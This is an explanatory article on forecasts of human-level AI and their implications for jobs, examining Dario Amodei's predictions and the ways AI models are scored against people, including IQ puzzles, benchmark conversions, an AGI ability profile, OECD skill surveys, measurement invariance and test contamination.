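# Forecasts that AI will match or exceed average human intelligence within a decade, and what they imply for jobs

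## What these forecasts claim

Forecasts of human-level artificial intelligence (AI) are predictions that machines will match or exceed people at mental work by some stated date. Researchers have made them since the field began in the 1950s. In the 2020s the heads of companies that build leading AI systems began making them too, often with dates less than ten years away, and some also predicted that employers would then need far fewer people. The popular version of the claim is that AI will soon be smarter than the average person, or than most people. The intelligence quotient (IQ) is the familiar scale for such comparisons, and testers have begun to give AI systems IQ scores too.

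### The IQ scale

An IQ is a score that ranks a person against other people on a set of mental tests. The word "quotient" is a leftover. Early testers divided a child's mental age by the child's real age and multiplied by 100, so an eight-year-old who did as well as a typical ten-year-old scored 125. Modern publishers give the test to a large sample of people and convert the raw scores so that they follow a bell curve (a normal distribution) with an average of 100 and a standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, of 15. Any IQ therefore corresponds to a percentile, the share of the reference population that scores below it:

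percentile = Φ((IQ − 100) / 15)

The part in brackets is the number of standard deviations the score lies above the average. Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, gives the share of a bell curve below that point.

| IQ | Standard deviations above average | Percentile | People in 10,000 who score higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 50th | 5,000 |
| 115 | 1 | 84th | 1,587 |
| 130 | 2 | 98th | 228 |
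| 145 | 3 | 99.9th | 13 |

IQ scores rank people relative to one another and do not measure an amount of intelligence. The scale has no true zero, so a person who scores 140 does not have twice the intelligence of a person who scores 70. The difference in ability between scores of 100 and 115 also may not equal the difference between 130 and 145.

The formula does determine how many people each additional point passes, and the number varies with the starting score. Moving from 100 to 101 passes about 266 people in every 10,000, while moving from 140 to 141 passes about 7. If a machine's score rose at a steady rate, it would pass 68% of people between 85 and 115, but only another 16% over the next 30 points. Its progress would seem to jump and then slow down because human scores cluster around the average. A claim that "AI overtook most people within a year" therefore partly reflects how human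 scores are distributed.

The level of performance that counts as average also changes over time. Raw scores on IQ tests rose through the 20th century in many parts of the world (the Flynn effect), and publishers reset the average to 100 whenever they revise a test, so people who take an older version nearly always average well above 100. Publishers also compare test-takers with others of about the same age, so it is unclear which age group a machine should be compared with.

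### Which people, and which work

"The average person" is the easiest target to place, at IQ 100, the 50th percentile. "Most people", taken literally, begins only one percentile higher, at the 51st. "Almost all people" has no fixed meaning, but if it means 99 in 100, it corresponds to about IQ 135. "A well-educated adult" is defined by schooling instead, so matching one requires knowledge as well as quickness with puzzles.

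None of these targets is quite the one that matters to employers, who hire people for their skill at particular work. An electrician or a lawyer is far better than the average person at wiring a house or drafting a will, and may be ordinary at everything else. A machine could therefore outperform the average person at every task in the economy and still be worse at each task than the person who currently does it.

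Surveys of AI researchers avoid this problem by specifying the work machines must do rather than the people they must match. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labour (FAOL) is the point at which machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report published by the research organisation RAND, notes that the median answers for the two dates in one large survey are 69 years apart. That gap is surprising, because an occupation is a bundle of tasks. The report attributes it to FAOL requiring machines to be in actual economic use, but the survey defines FAOL by what could be built. Much of the gap therefore probably comes from how people react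 to the two wordings. The report also notes that framing alone can shift answers by ten to fifteen years, even when the definition stays the same.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the least precisely defined of these terms. Broadly, it means AI that matches people across a wide range of mental work. Sarma and colleagues define it as systems that can do most economically valuable work, in many domains, at or above human level. This is an easier target than HLMI, which requires AI to do every task. Journalists often use a much more demanding definition. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* uses both "AGI" and "superintelligence" to mean a system that could outperform human intelligence on all fronts.

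Gizmodo lists forecasts by several company leaders, but the forecasts are for different milestones, so their dates can't be meaningfully averaged. Elon Musk expected AI more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025, and more intelligent than all humans combined by 2030. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, expected AGI before the end of Donald Trump's presidential term, which runs to January 2029.

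### Dario Amodei's two forecasts

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has spoken publicly several times about both how capable AI will become and what that implies for jobs. In January 2025, at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos, he said that AI systems "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" would exist by 2026 or 2027. PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Sees AI-Powered Advances Doubling Human Lifespans* gives the same dates and adds that his confidence had grown over the previous three to six months. He thought some models were starting to be as good as PhD students in mathematics, programming and biology.

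He was less definite in another interview at Davos, quoted by Windows Central, where he said "I don't know if it'll be 2027". He thought it plausible that it would take longer, though not "a whole bunch longer". AI would surpass all humans at everything, "even robotics", after that. The widely repeated version of his forecast omitted his uncertainty about the date and the hint that "almost all things" excludes much physical work.

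Amodei had already set a higher standard in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Anthropic cited that essay in March 2025 when it told the White House's science office that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, with intellectual abilities at or above those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* treats this as the company's official prediction. One person in a hundred meets the standard of "better than almost all humans", but very few of those people are "level with a Nobel laureate". The two phrases are more likely to be loose descriptions of one imagined system than a sign that Amodei expected machines to go from the first standard to the second in months.

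In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, Amodei repeated in full his 2024 description of an AI system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. The system can work alone on a task for hours, days or weeks, has every tool available to a person working at a computer, and runs in millions of copies at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He wrote that it could be one to two years away, or "considerably further out". He saw a decent chance that it would arrive in one to two years and a very strong chance that it would arrive within the next few. Two years from that essay is January 2028, somewhat later than the date in Anthropic's March 2025 statement.

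The employment forecast, published on 28 May 2025 in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), is that AI could, within one to five years, eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20%. The 10–20% range is the reporters' paraphrase. The closest direct quotation describes a scenario in which cancer is cured, the economy grows at 10% a year and "20% of people don't have jobs", which Axios presents as one very possible outcome. The share of people without jobs differs from the unemployment rate because it includes students, pensioners and anyone who has stopped looking for work, while the unemployment rate counts only people who are looking, as a share of those working or looking.

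Amodei attached a condition when he repeated the forecast on *60 Minutes* in November 2025. He said that "without intervention" it was hard to imagine that there would be no significant effect on jobs, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*. This version is at least partly conditional, because good policy could prevent it from coming true. By January 2026 he had also softened the wording. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes him as expecting AI to "disrupt" half of entry-level white-collar jobs over one to five years, and a disrupted job may survive in altered form.

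He also complained in the essay that some readers had missed the time range and taken him to mean that AI was already displacing workers, which he thought it probably was not. The range runs from May 2026 to May 2030, counting from the first interview.

### Four links

Amodei's argument, like any other that runs from machine intelligence to mass unemployment, depends on four links.

- **A human scale.** Someone has to place the machine among people, at the level of "almost all humans" or a Nobel laureate.
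- **A projected date.** Someone has to say when the machine will reach that place.
- **From ability to tasks.** The ability has to turn into work that the machine does in real workplaces.
- **From tasks to employment.** The loss of those tasks has to leave people without jobs.

In a CNN interview that KRDO carried, Amodei placed current AI at the level of "a smart college student". He bases the date in his forecast on scaling laws, the observation that AI systems improve predictably as developers add computing power and training tasks, though he grants that the trend may not continue. He also told CNN that AI could already do the tasks that make up an entry-level office job, such as summarising a document, combining sources into a report and writing code.

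In the essay he argues that AI is overtaking the least able workers first and then progressively more able ones, in white-collar work generally as it did in programming. It would then threaten people of "lower intellectual ability" in all occupations at once, and they could not escape by retraining. This prediction that people will lose their jobs in order of IQ holds only if the tasks that are hard for AI are also the ones less able people find hard.

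A reader who gives each link a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the whole chain 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24%. That is the chance that the argument works as stated, but its conclusion could still come true in another way, because machines can replace workers without having human-like intelligence. Combine harvesters and other machines took over nearly all the work of farming, which, as Amodei notes, employed 90% of Americans 250 years ago and now employs a low single-digit percentage. The same history also weakens his argument, because workers moved to factories and later to offices, and there was no lasting mass unemployment. He replies that AI will be good at the new jobs too.

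AI can also be able to do work before firms use it for that work. Amodei expects powerful AI well before the end of his five-year range for jobs, and he attributes the gap to the years many firms will take to adopt it. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, points to gaps in what the systems do. He found no occupation in the US Labor Department's catalogue for which Claude handles every task, according to *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

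Amodei has wavered on how automating tasks will affect employment. In May 2026, as Lichtenberg recounts, he suggested that if AI automates 90% of a job, people will do the remaining 10% and become about ten times as productive. A month later he said that lasting job loss might be "an intrinsic property of the technology". He could have made both statements without changing his view of what AI will be able to do.

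The forecast of 10–20% unemployment does not follow from the forecast about entry-level jobs alone, because it also depends on how many such jobs exist and how quickly people who lose them find other work. US unemployment was 4.2% in June 2026. If half of all entry-level white-collar jobs vanished and nobody who lost one found other work, unemployment would reach 10% only if those jobs had made up about 12% of all employment, and 20% only if they had made up about a third. If some of these people found new jobs, the shares would have to be larger, unless the losses spread to other kinds of work.

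*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), by economists at Anthropic and elsewhere, makes such assumptions explicit. It feeds different paths of AI capability into a model in which displaced workers must search for jobs in other occupations. In the modest scenario, AI adds 0.1 percentage points to unemployment by 2030. In the extreme scenario, where AI systems probably improve themselves and adoption is faster, economy-wide unemployment rises to 11.9%, near the bottom of the range that Axios attributed to Amodei. The paper gives no probability for either scenario.

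## How AI systems are scored against people

Amodei's comparison of current AI with a smart college student is an impression, not a measurement. Testers arrive at more exact claims, such as "smarter than 98% of people", by giving a model a set of questions, or taking its existing results, and converting the outcome into a percentile among people. They test different abilities and compare models with different groups of people, so the same model can rank in the top 1% on one test and well below that on another.

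### IQ tests

Many of the IQ scores that news sites report for AI come from TrackingAI, Maxim Lott's website. Its main test is the free online *IQ Test* from Mensa Norway, the Norwegian branch of a society for people with high IQs. The test allows 25 minutes for 35 visual pattern puzzles. The puzzles get harder, but each is worth one point and wrong answers lose no points, so guessing can only help. Mensa Norway converts the number of right answers into a score between 85 and 145, which it describes as an indication and no substitute for a professional test.

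When Lott first showed chatbots the IQ puzzles as images, they all failed. ChatGPT-4 sometimes reasoned correctly about a picture it had misread, so he described every puzzle in words, precisely enough that a smart blind person could in theory draw it. His post *AIs ranked by IQ* (2024) reports that ChatGPT-4 averaged 13 right answers out of 35 over two attempts at the verbal version. That converts to an IQ of 85, the lowest score the test gives. To rank weaker models, Lott extended the scale downwards at 3 IQ points per question, the rate he had observed near the bottom. Random guessing scores 63.5 on the extended scale. Claude 3, released while he was writing, was the first model to score above 100.

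Only a few right answers separate high scores. If 13 right answers give a score of 85 and all 35 give 145, each of the other 22 adds about 2.7 points on average, so the nine points between 136 and 145 amount to three or four puzzles.

OpenAI's o1 model solved 25 of the 35 questions, and on that basis The Deep Dive's *OpenAI’s Latest Chatbot Aces IQ Test* called it smarter than nine out of ten people. In April 2025 its successor, o3, scored 136. CryptoSlate's *OpenAI’s o3 scores 136 on Mensa Norway test* reported that this surpassed 98% of people. On the IQ curve, 136 surpasses 99.2%, and the 98% probably refers to Mensa's usual entry requirement.

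The Mensa puzzles are public and may be in a model's training data, so Lott wrote a second set of questions and kept them offline. On that test o3 scored 116, which put it in about the top 14% of people, down from the top 1% on the Mensa test. Grok-4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, had a smaller gap, scoring 136 on the Mensa test and 126 offline, according to AIgazine's *Grok-4 Expert Mode scores 136 on AI IQ tests*. Its offline score ranked second in November 2025, behind Google's Gemini 3 Pro, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok-4 Hits 126 IQ and Challenges Gemini 3 Pro*.

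Memorised answers are the obvious explanation for the lower offline score, but the offline test may also be harder. Memorisation can't explain the whole ranking, since o1 still led the other models on the unpublished questions. The offline score is still safer to quote.

By April 2026 the leading models had reached the top score on the Mensa Norway test. Pulse's *The Smartest AI Models of 2026* (2026) lists Grok-4.20 Expert Mode and the image-reading version of GPT-5.4 Pro at the maximum of 145, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 141. CryptoSlate's *GPT-5.4 Pro jumps to 150 IQ on MESNA Norway test* reports a score of 150 for the text version of GPT-5.4 Pro, higher than 99.96% of people. That percentage is right for an IQ of 150, but the Mensa Norway test doesn't give scores above 145, so TrackingAI must have extended the scale upwards, presumably much as Lott had extended it downwards. The five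 extra points matter more than they seem to, because 13 people in 10,000 score above 145 and only about 4 score above 150.

These 35 puzzles are saturated, meaning that leading systems score so near the maximum that the test no longer tells them apart. A stronger model released after April 2026 could hardly score higher.

AI models are also at less of a disadvantage than they were when IQ puzzles are presented as images instead of text. In June 2025, o3 scored 133 with the puzzles in words and 86 with the pictures, according to TrackingAI. Voronoi's *Comparing the IQ of AI Models* (2025) shows only text versions in that month's top ten. According to Analytics Vidhya's *IQ of AI*, GPT-5.2 Pro later scored 135 from images, and GPT-5.4 Pro then reached 145.

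Pattern puzzles are also only one part of a full IQ test. In Scientific American's *I Gave ChatGPT an IQ Test. Here's What I Discovered*, a psychologist describes giving an early ChatGPT the parts of a clinical test that need only language. It excelled at defining words and got the maximum score on two other parts, Similarities and Information. A test with only verbal questions would have given that version a near-perfect score, while Lott's picture puzzles would not have produced a valid one.

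### Benchmarks converted into IQs

AI IQ, a website that attracted attention in May 2026, estimates AI models' IQs from their results on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for scoring and comparing AI systems. It doesn't give the models an IQ test. VentureBeat's *AI IQ is here* (2026) reports a score of about 136 for GPT-5.5 and a rise of roughly 60 points among leading models in the 30 months from October 2023.

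The site's makers choose the conversion. Suppose they decide that solving 40% of a hard mathematics benchmark corresponds to an IQ of 110 and solving 80% corresponds to 130. A model that solves 60% then gets 120. If they had set the upper point at 150 instead, the same model would get 130. The procedure doesn't require testing ordinary people on the benchmark, so the link to the bell curve rests only on the makers' judgement of how rare each level of performance would be.

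The site's separate score for emotional intelligence depends on the same kind of judgement. It combines two Elo ratings, a system borrowed from chess in which a competitor gains points by beating others. According to VentureBeat, one rating comes from EQ-Bench 3, a test of emotional skill, and the other from Arena, where people choose between the answers of two models. These ratings compare models with each other, not with people. Claude models also do some of the judging for one emotional benchmark, so AI IQ applies a penalty of its own choosing to Anthropic's systems to offset possible favouritism, according to *AI benchmarking site maps LLMs on a human IQ scale*.

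The site AI IQ gave GPT-5.5 a score of about 136, a month after another site, TrackingAI, gave its predecessor, GPT-5.4 Pro, 150. About 82 people in 10,000 score above 136, roughly 20 times as many as score above 150. Both sites call their scores IQ, but they measure different things. Progress in AI can't explain why the newer model scored lower.

Some AI scores look like IQs but aren't measured against people. The *ECI frontier trend* from Epoch AI, a research group, lists GPT-5 at exactly 150 and Claude Fable 5 at about 162. The index combines many benchmarks, and Epoch AI sets its scale by assigning fixed values to particular models, so a score of 162 doesn't correspond to a percentile of the human population.

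One group has tried to replace hand-picked conversions with data on people. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, object that "human level" usually means the level of whoever was easy to recruit, often graduate students or paid online workers. They want to know how the whole world population would do. They start from questions in five existing sources, including international school tests and a British health study, for which the share of people who answered correctly is known. A language model rates how much each question demands of 18 abilities and areas of knowledge, on levels from 0 upwards. A language model also reads a description of the people who took the test and estimates what share of the world would have succeeded. The level L and that share p should then fit a simple rule:

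p = B^(−L)

B is the factor by which success becomes rarer at each level. If B is 10, one person in 1,000 succeeds at level 3. Romero and colleagues first set B to 10 for every ability, but then estimated from the data that it was about 32 for the volume of material in a task, about 5 for knowledge and close to 1 for comprehension. Roughly one person in 33,000 therefore succeeds at level 3 for volume and one in 130 for knowledge, while for comprehension success is hardly rarer at the higher levels than at the lower ones. A model with the same level on every ability would rank very differently among people depending on the ability. After the correction, current AI is further ahead of people in knowledge than in other abilities.

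Extrapolating from a sample of test-takers to the whole world is the weak step. Romero and colleagues tested it by asking language models to predict a full sample's results from those of a subgroup, such as the younger test-takers. On a set of reasoning puzzles, the predictions were off by 3 to 4 percentage points on average, compared with 7 points for the subgroup's own results. On an international test of school mathematics and science, they were off by 12 to 16 points. They also correlated less well with the true results on that test (about 0.5 to 0.7) than the subgroup's unadjusted results did (about 0.83), so the adjustment made the estimates worse. Extrapolating to eight billion people, most of whom live in places that such tests barely cover, is harder still.

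### A profile of ten abilities

Another approach checks whether a system has each of the main abilities of an educated person, instead of ranking it. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that is at least as versatile and skilled at mental work as a well-educated adult. It takes ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed over a century by finding which mental tests the same people tend to do well on. Most major clinical IQ tests now follow this theory. Each ability is worth up to 10 points, so a total of 100 means AGI.

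| Ability | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | From recognising letters to composing text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | From arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | New problems that need deduction, induction or planning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information in mind | 2 | 4 |
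| Long-term memory storage | Learning from recent experience and keeping it | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Fast recall without invented facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Interpreting and producing images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple mental tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5's total of 57 is the number of points it earned out of 100, not a percentile. Many adults would presumably score below 100 too, since the target is a well-educated adult.

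The choice to weight the abilities equally favours breadth and determines much of the result. Each ability can earn at most 10 points, so a system that scored zero on memory storage and full marks on everything else would get 90, however far it surpassed people at mathematics. GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics, so later advances there can't raise a model's total. Induction, the ability closest to the Mensa puzzles, counts for only 4 points in 100, and GPT-5 earned 2 of them.

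GPT-5's zeros are more informative than its total. It scored zero on memory storage, which includes recalling yesterday's conversation or a format learned earlier in the week. It also scored zero on avoiding invented facts, worth 4 points, and on adaptation, worth 1. The example for adaptation is a card-sorting task in which the person must work out an unstated rule from being told "right" or "wrong". Office work ordinarily requires these abilities, and an IQ score from pattern puzzles wouldn't show that they are missing.

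Hendrycks and colleagues specify what to test but don't supply a fixed set of questions. Anyone can do the assessment by hand with the best tests available at the time. This makes it hard for developers to train a model for the exam, but two assessors could reach different totals. Hendrycks and colleagues scored only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and Epoch AI's index alone lists six later models that score higher than GPT-5 Pro, so 57 is a figure for 2025. The assessment also leaves out physical skills and specialised job knowledge, and Hendrycks and colleagues say the score doesn't directly predict automation.

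### The adult skills survey

Only the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, has compared AI with a large, representative sample of adults. Its Survey of Adult Skills (PIAAC) tests people aged 16 to 65 on everyday literacy and numeracy, such as finding a fact in a newspaper article or managing a budget. About 250,000 people in 39 countries took part in the first round, between 2011 and 2018. The survey places questions and people on the same 500-point scale, which it divides into levels. A person in the middle of Level 2 correctly answers about two-thirds of Level 2 questions, 92% of Level 1 questions and 26% of Level 3 questions.

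The AI scores in the OECD's *Is Education Losing the Race with Technology?* (2023) come from expert judgment, and no AI system took the test. In 2021, 11 computer scientists reviewed 57 literacy questions and 56 numeracy questions and judged whether AI could answer each one. They chose between 0% ("No, AI cannot do it"), 25%, 50%, 75%, 100% and "Don't know". They were asked to imagine a research team with one year and $1 million to adapt existing techniques, building one system for literacy and another for numeracy. They then discussed their disagreements and could revise their answers. A question counted as solved if more experts chose 75% or 100% than chose 0% or 25%.

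| | Literacy questions answered | Numeracy questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| AI, by majority of experts | 80% | 66% |
| Average adult | 50% | 57% |
| Adult at Level 2 | 41% | 52% |
| Adult at Level 3 | 67% | 74% |
| Adult at Level 4 | 86% | 90% |

The OECD concluded from this that AI could outperform 90% of adults in literacy and 57–88% in numeracy. The literacy figure counts everyone at Level 3 (35% of adults) or below (54%) as outperformed. This is roughly fair, since AI's score of 80% lies between those of Level 3 and Level 4 adults, though people near the top of Level 3 might well match it. The numeracy range is wide because it was hard to decide whether AI belonged at Level 2 or Level 3.

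Five of the experts thought AI would fail most of the numeracy questions and five thought it would pass most of them, so a single vote often settled a question. Four specialists in mathematical reasoning joined later but didn't resolve the dispute. Even in literacy, where the experts agreed more, their estimates of the share of questions AI would answer ranged from 46% to 100%, the OECD reports. Much of the disagreement arose because the experts had different systems in mind. Some pictured a narrow program for each type of question, while those who pictured a general system that could also handle similar questions outside the test gave lower ratings.

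The OECD first ran the exercise in 2016 and published the results in 2017. The experts then expected AI to answer 55% of the literacy questions correctly, which the OECD placed at about Level 2, a level that more than half of adults did not exceed. Five years later, the expected score was 25 percentage points higher, and the share of adults at or below AI's level had risen from a little over half to about nine in ten. The share rose so much because many adults score near the average, as they do on the IQ scale. In numeracy, the ratings fell between 2016 and 2021, which the OECD considers implausible and suspects was due to the method. Despite the lower numeracy ratings, the 2021 experts expected AI to solve every question in both subjects by 2026.

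The survey also shows how many workers use these skills. In the 2023 study, 59% of the workforce used literacy skills daily and were at Level 3 or below, the range that AI had reached. The figure for numeracy was 27% if AI was at Level 2 and 44% if it was at Level 3. Fewer than 1% of workers used either skill daily without also using others, such as organising or co-operating, so AI would need much more than a worker's reading ability to match the worker.

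The OECD has since tested actual models on tasks from PISA, its test of 15-year-olds. *Putting AI to the test* reports that GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, solved 35% of the mathematics tasks, while the students solved 51%. In reading and science, both GPT versions tested beat the average student. PISA tests teenagers rather than the adults PIAAC covers, but the mathematics result fits the sceptical half of the 2021 panel better than the optimistic half, at least for a model without special preparation. PIAAC also has newer data on adults. Andreas Schleicher, the OECD's director for education and skills, says the 2022–23 round covered 160,000 adults, who represent 673 million people in 31 countries.

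In June 2025 the OECD added a broader scheme, the AI Capability Indicators. It covers nine human abilities: language, social interaction, problem solving, creativity, critical thinking, learning and memory, vision, manipulation of objects, and robotic intelligence. According to the OECD, 32 experts wrote the technical chapters and 25 others reviewed them. Each ability has a five-level scale towards full human equivalence, with the capabilities hardest for AI at the top. A level therefore describes what systems can do, not how many people they surpass. The OECD wanted such descriptions because even AI researchers can't tell from a benchmark result how a system will perform in real situations.

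These ratings quickly became dated because they cover only systems released up to the end of 2024. The OECD's *From PISA to AI* leaves "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before answering, to the next edition. The OECD still used the indicators in May 2026 to measure how close AI is to meeting the demands of each occupation. Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities* reports that office and administrative support was closest to what current AI can do, and the OECD stressed that this wasn't a prediction of job losses.

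The table sets the main methods side by side.

| Method | Whom it compares AI with | Latest result | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mensa Norway test on TrackingAI | General population, average 100 | GPT-5.4 Pro at 150, on a test that stops at 145 (April 2026, CryptoSlate) | Everything except pattern puzzles, and any difference above 145 |
| TrackingAI's offline test | The same scale | Grok-4 at 126, second to Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025, IBTimes UK) | Most abilities other than reasoning |
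| AI IQ | An IQ curve that the site's makers fit to benchmarks | GPT-5.5 at about 136 (May 2026, VentureBeat) | A human sample that has done the same tasks |
| AGI score | A well-educated adult | GPT-5 at 57 out of 100 (October 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues) | Physical skills, job knowledge, and any performance above the adult standard |
| Adult skills survey | Adults aged 16 to 65 | Above 90% of adults in literacy and 57–88% in numeracy (expert ratings from 2021, OECD) | Most skills other than reading and everyday mathematics, and any actual test of a model |
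| AI Capability Indicators | The range of human abilities used in jobs | Levels for systems up to the end of 2024 (OECD) | Reasoning models, and the share of people that AI surpasses |

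## Whether a machine's score means what a person's does

People's mental abilities vary together, so a person who scores 136 on a set of pattern puzzles probably also has a large vocabulary, does arithmetic quickly and learns new procedures easily, although the puzzles test none of these things. Someone who reads that an AI model has an IQ of 136 is likely to assume the same about the model, but a machine's abilities may not vary together in the same way.

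### What an IQ predicts in people

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) reviews human studies in which the average correlation between such tests is about 0.45 to 0.50, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Factor analysis, which finds a few underlying quantities behind many correlated measurements, yields one factor that accounts for 40–50% of the differences in test results. Narrower abilities and measurement error account for the rest. Psychologists call this one factor the general factor, or g, and an IQ is roughly an estimate of a person's g.

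Psychologists disagree about what g is. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) distinguishes the correlation between people's scores on different mental tests, which many studies have confirmed, from the theory that a single mental capacity causes it. Charles Spearman, who described the pattern in 1904, thought of g as a kind of mental energy. Later theorists proposed that scores correlate because the tests draw on overlapping sets of small processes, or because abilities help one another to develop. The cause hardly matters for predicting how a person will do, but a machine may lack whatever produces the correlations in people.

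Employers rely on g when they give applicants mental tests. In 1998 Frank Schmidt and John Hunter put the correlation between general mental ability and job performance at 0.51, and thousands of publications have cited their summary. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) concluded in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* that the true relationships for such selection methods were considerably weaker, and estimated the correlation for mental ability at 0.31.

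The difference comes mostly from a statistical correction. If a firm hires only high scorers, its employees' scores vary less than its applicants' scores, so the correlation between scores and performance looks weaker than it would among all applicants. Researchers therefore adjust the correlation upwards. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, explain that the size of the adjustment came from studies that tested applicants before hiring. But about 80% of studies tested existing employees, whom the firm had usually chosen by other means. Hiring had barely narrowed the range of their scores, so the adjustment was too large for those studies.

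Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in performance that is associated with variation in test scores. The last column below shows what the correlation implies for someone with an IQ of 115.

| Estimate | Correlation | Variance explained | Expected rank in job performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schmidt and Hunter (1998) | 0.51 | 26% | About the 70th percentile |
| Sackett and colleagues (2022) | 0.31 | 10% | 62nd percentile |
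| Griebe and colleagues (2022), studies since 2000 only | 0.23 | 5% | 59th percentile |

Griebe and colleagues got the lowest estimate by combining 113 studies. They suspect that manufacturing jobs, which dominated the older data, depended more on individual skill at the task and less on teamwork. The correction is still disputed. *Response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection* defends it and rejects the conclusion that mental ability predicts performance much less well than psychologists had thought. Even on the higher estimate, test scores don't account for about three-quarters of the differences in workers' performance. Structured interviews (0.42) and tests of job knowledge (0.40) now predict performance better than general ability does.

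The correlations of 0.51 and 0.31 don't apply to machines, because researchers calculated them across people. Nearly all people can remember what a colleague said yesterday and notice when they are stuck. Work depends on these abilities, but the abilities vary so little between workers that they contribute almost nothing to the correlations. A model may lack one entirely, as GPT-5 lacked long-term memory storage in the assessment by Hendrycks and colleagues. Finding the equivalent figure for machines would require giving many models an IQ test, putting them all to work in the same jobs and checking whether the higher scorers did better.

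### Measurement invariance

Psychologists faced a similar problem with groups of people. If a reasoning test uses difficult English, someone who learned English late may score lower than a native speaker who reasons equally well. A test has measurement invariance when it measures the same thing in the same way in both groups. William Meredith's 1993 definition states the condition as

F(X | ξ, group) = F(X | ξ)

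X stands for the answers, ξ (the Greek letter xi) for the ability or trait the test should measure, and F for the probability distribution of the answers. Once a test-taker's ability is known, also knowing their group must not change the prediction of how they will answer.

Researchers usually check the condition with a simple model of each question:

X_i = α_i + λ_i ξ + ε_i

The answer to a test question depends on a starting point, the trait being measured, and random error. The question's loading is how strongly the answer depends on the trait. If the loading is lower for machines than for people, the question is a poorer measure of the trait in machines. If the loadings are equal but the starting point is higher for machines, perhaps because the web is full of similar puzzles, a machine will outscore a person of the same ability. Comparing average scores therefore requires the loadings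 and starting points to be the same for machines and people, as Lin (2026) points out in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*.

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests*, argue that testers have routinely skipped this check. They compare the practice to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm, where the monitor may display a number even though the robot has no pulse.

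Sühr and colleagues demonstrate this with a personality test. One item asks how far test-takers agree that they are inventive and find clever ways to do things. It should measure open-mindedness, and in a sample of 470 people its loading on that trait was 0.60, which means that open-mindedness explained 36% of the variation in answers. The researchers also gave the test to GPT-4 100 times and treated the 100 sets of answers as a population. The item's loading on open-mindedness was only 0.25, so the trait explained about 6% of the variation, and its loading on neuroticism was almost as high, at 0.24. GPT-4 gave the same answer every time on 18 of the test's 60 items, so those items had no variation to analyse.

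This is weak evidence about intelligence tests, because GPT-4 dates from 2023 and personality questions have no right answers. The 100 runs also differ mainly because a model picks its words partly at random, whereas 470 people differ in upbringing, genes and much else. Sühr and colleagues concede that treating a model as a population is disputable, though they report that other set-ups, such as asking the model to play different characters, also failed the check. They have a stronger case that anyone who reads a model's score as a human IQ should first show that the test works the same way for models as for people.

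Models also sometimes seem to reach right answers differently from people. Lin cites a test of whether GPT-4 could tell what a character in a story falsely believed. GPT-4 was right 97.5% of the time in one version, but never right when the testers changed the story so that an object was on top of a box instead of inside it. Newer models may well pass both versions, but in 2025 o3's score on the Mensa puzzles still differed by 47 points between the verbal and picture forms.

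A score of 33 out of 35 is still an accurate count of the puzzles a model solved, however it solved them. Sühr and colleagues also accept that benchmarks are useful for ranking models. Invariance matters when someone uses the puzzle results to infer what else the model can do.

### Test questions in the training data

Language models learn by predicting text, much of which their developers collect from the web. If that text includes a test question with its answer, a model can learn to reproduce the answer without being able to work it out. Researchers call this contamination. Its effect on a score is easy to calculate if the leaked questions are of average difficulty and the model has memorised all of them:

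score = c + (1 − c) × p

Here c is the share of questions that leaked and p is the share the model could solve unaided. A model that could solve 60% of a test scores 70% if a quarter of the questions leaked. On the Mensa Norway test, where each right answer is worth about 2.7 points, a model gains 13 or 14 IQ points by memorising five puzzles it would otherwise have missed. Contamination also undermines invariance, because a model that has memorised an answer gets the question right whatever its ability.

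Even if a model's training data contains no copied benchmark questions, its developers may have trained it on similar ones, a practice nicknamed "benchmaxxing". The model gains a real skill, but a narrower one than people might infer from its score, like a pupil who has practised only on past exam papers. Keeping questions unpublished, as Lott did, prevents exact copying but not this kind of practice. Sühr and colleagues mention another remedy, giving every model the same extra training on the task before the test. This makes models more comparable with one another, but not with people who take the test unprepared.

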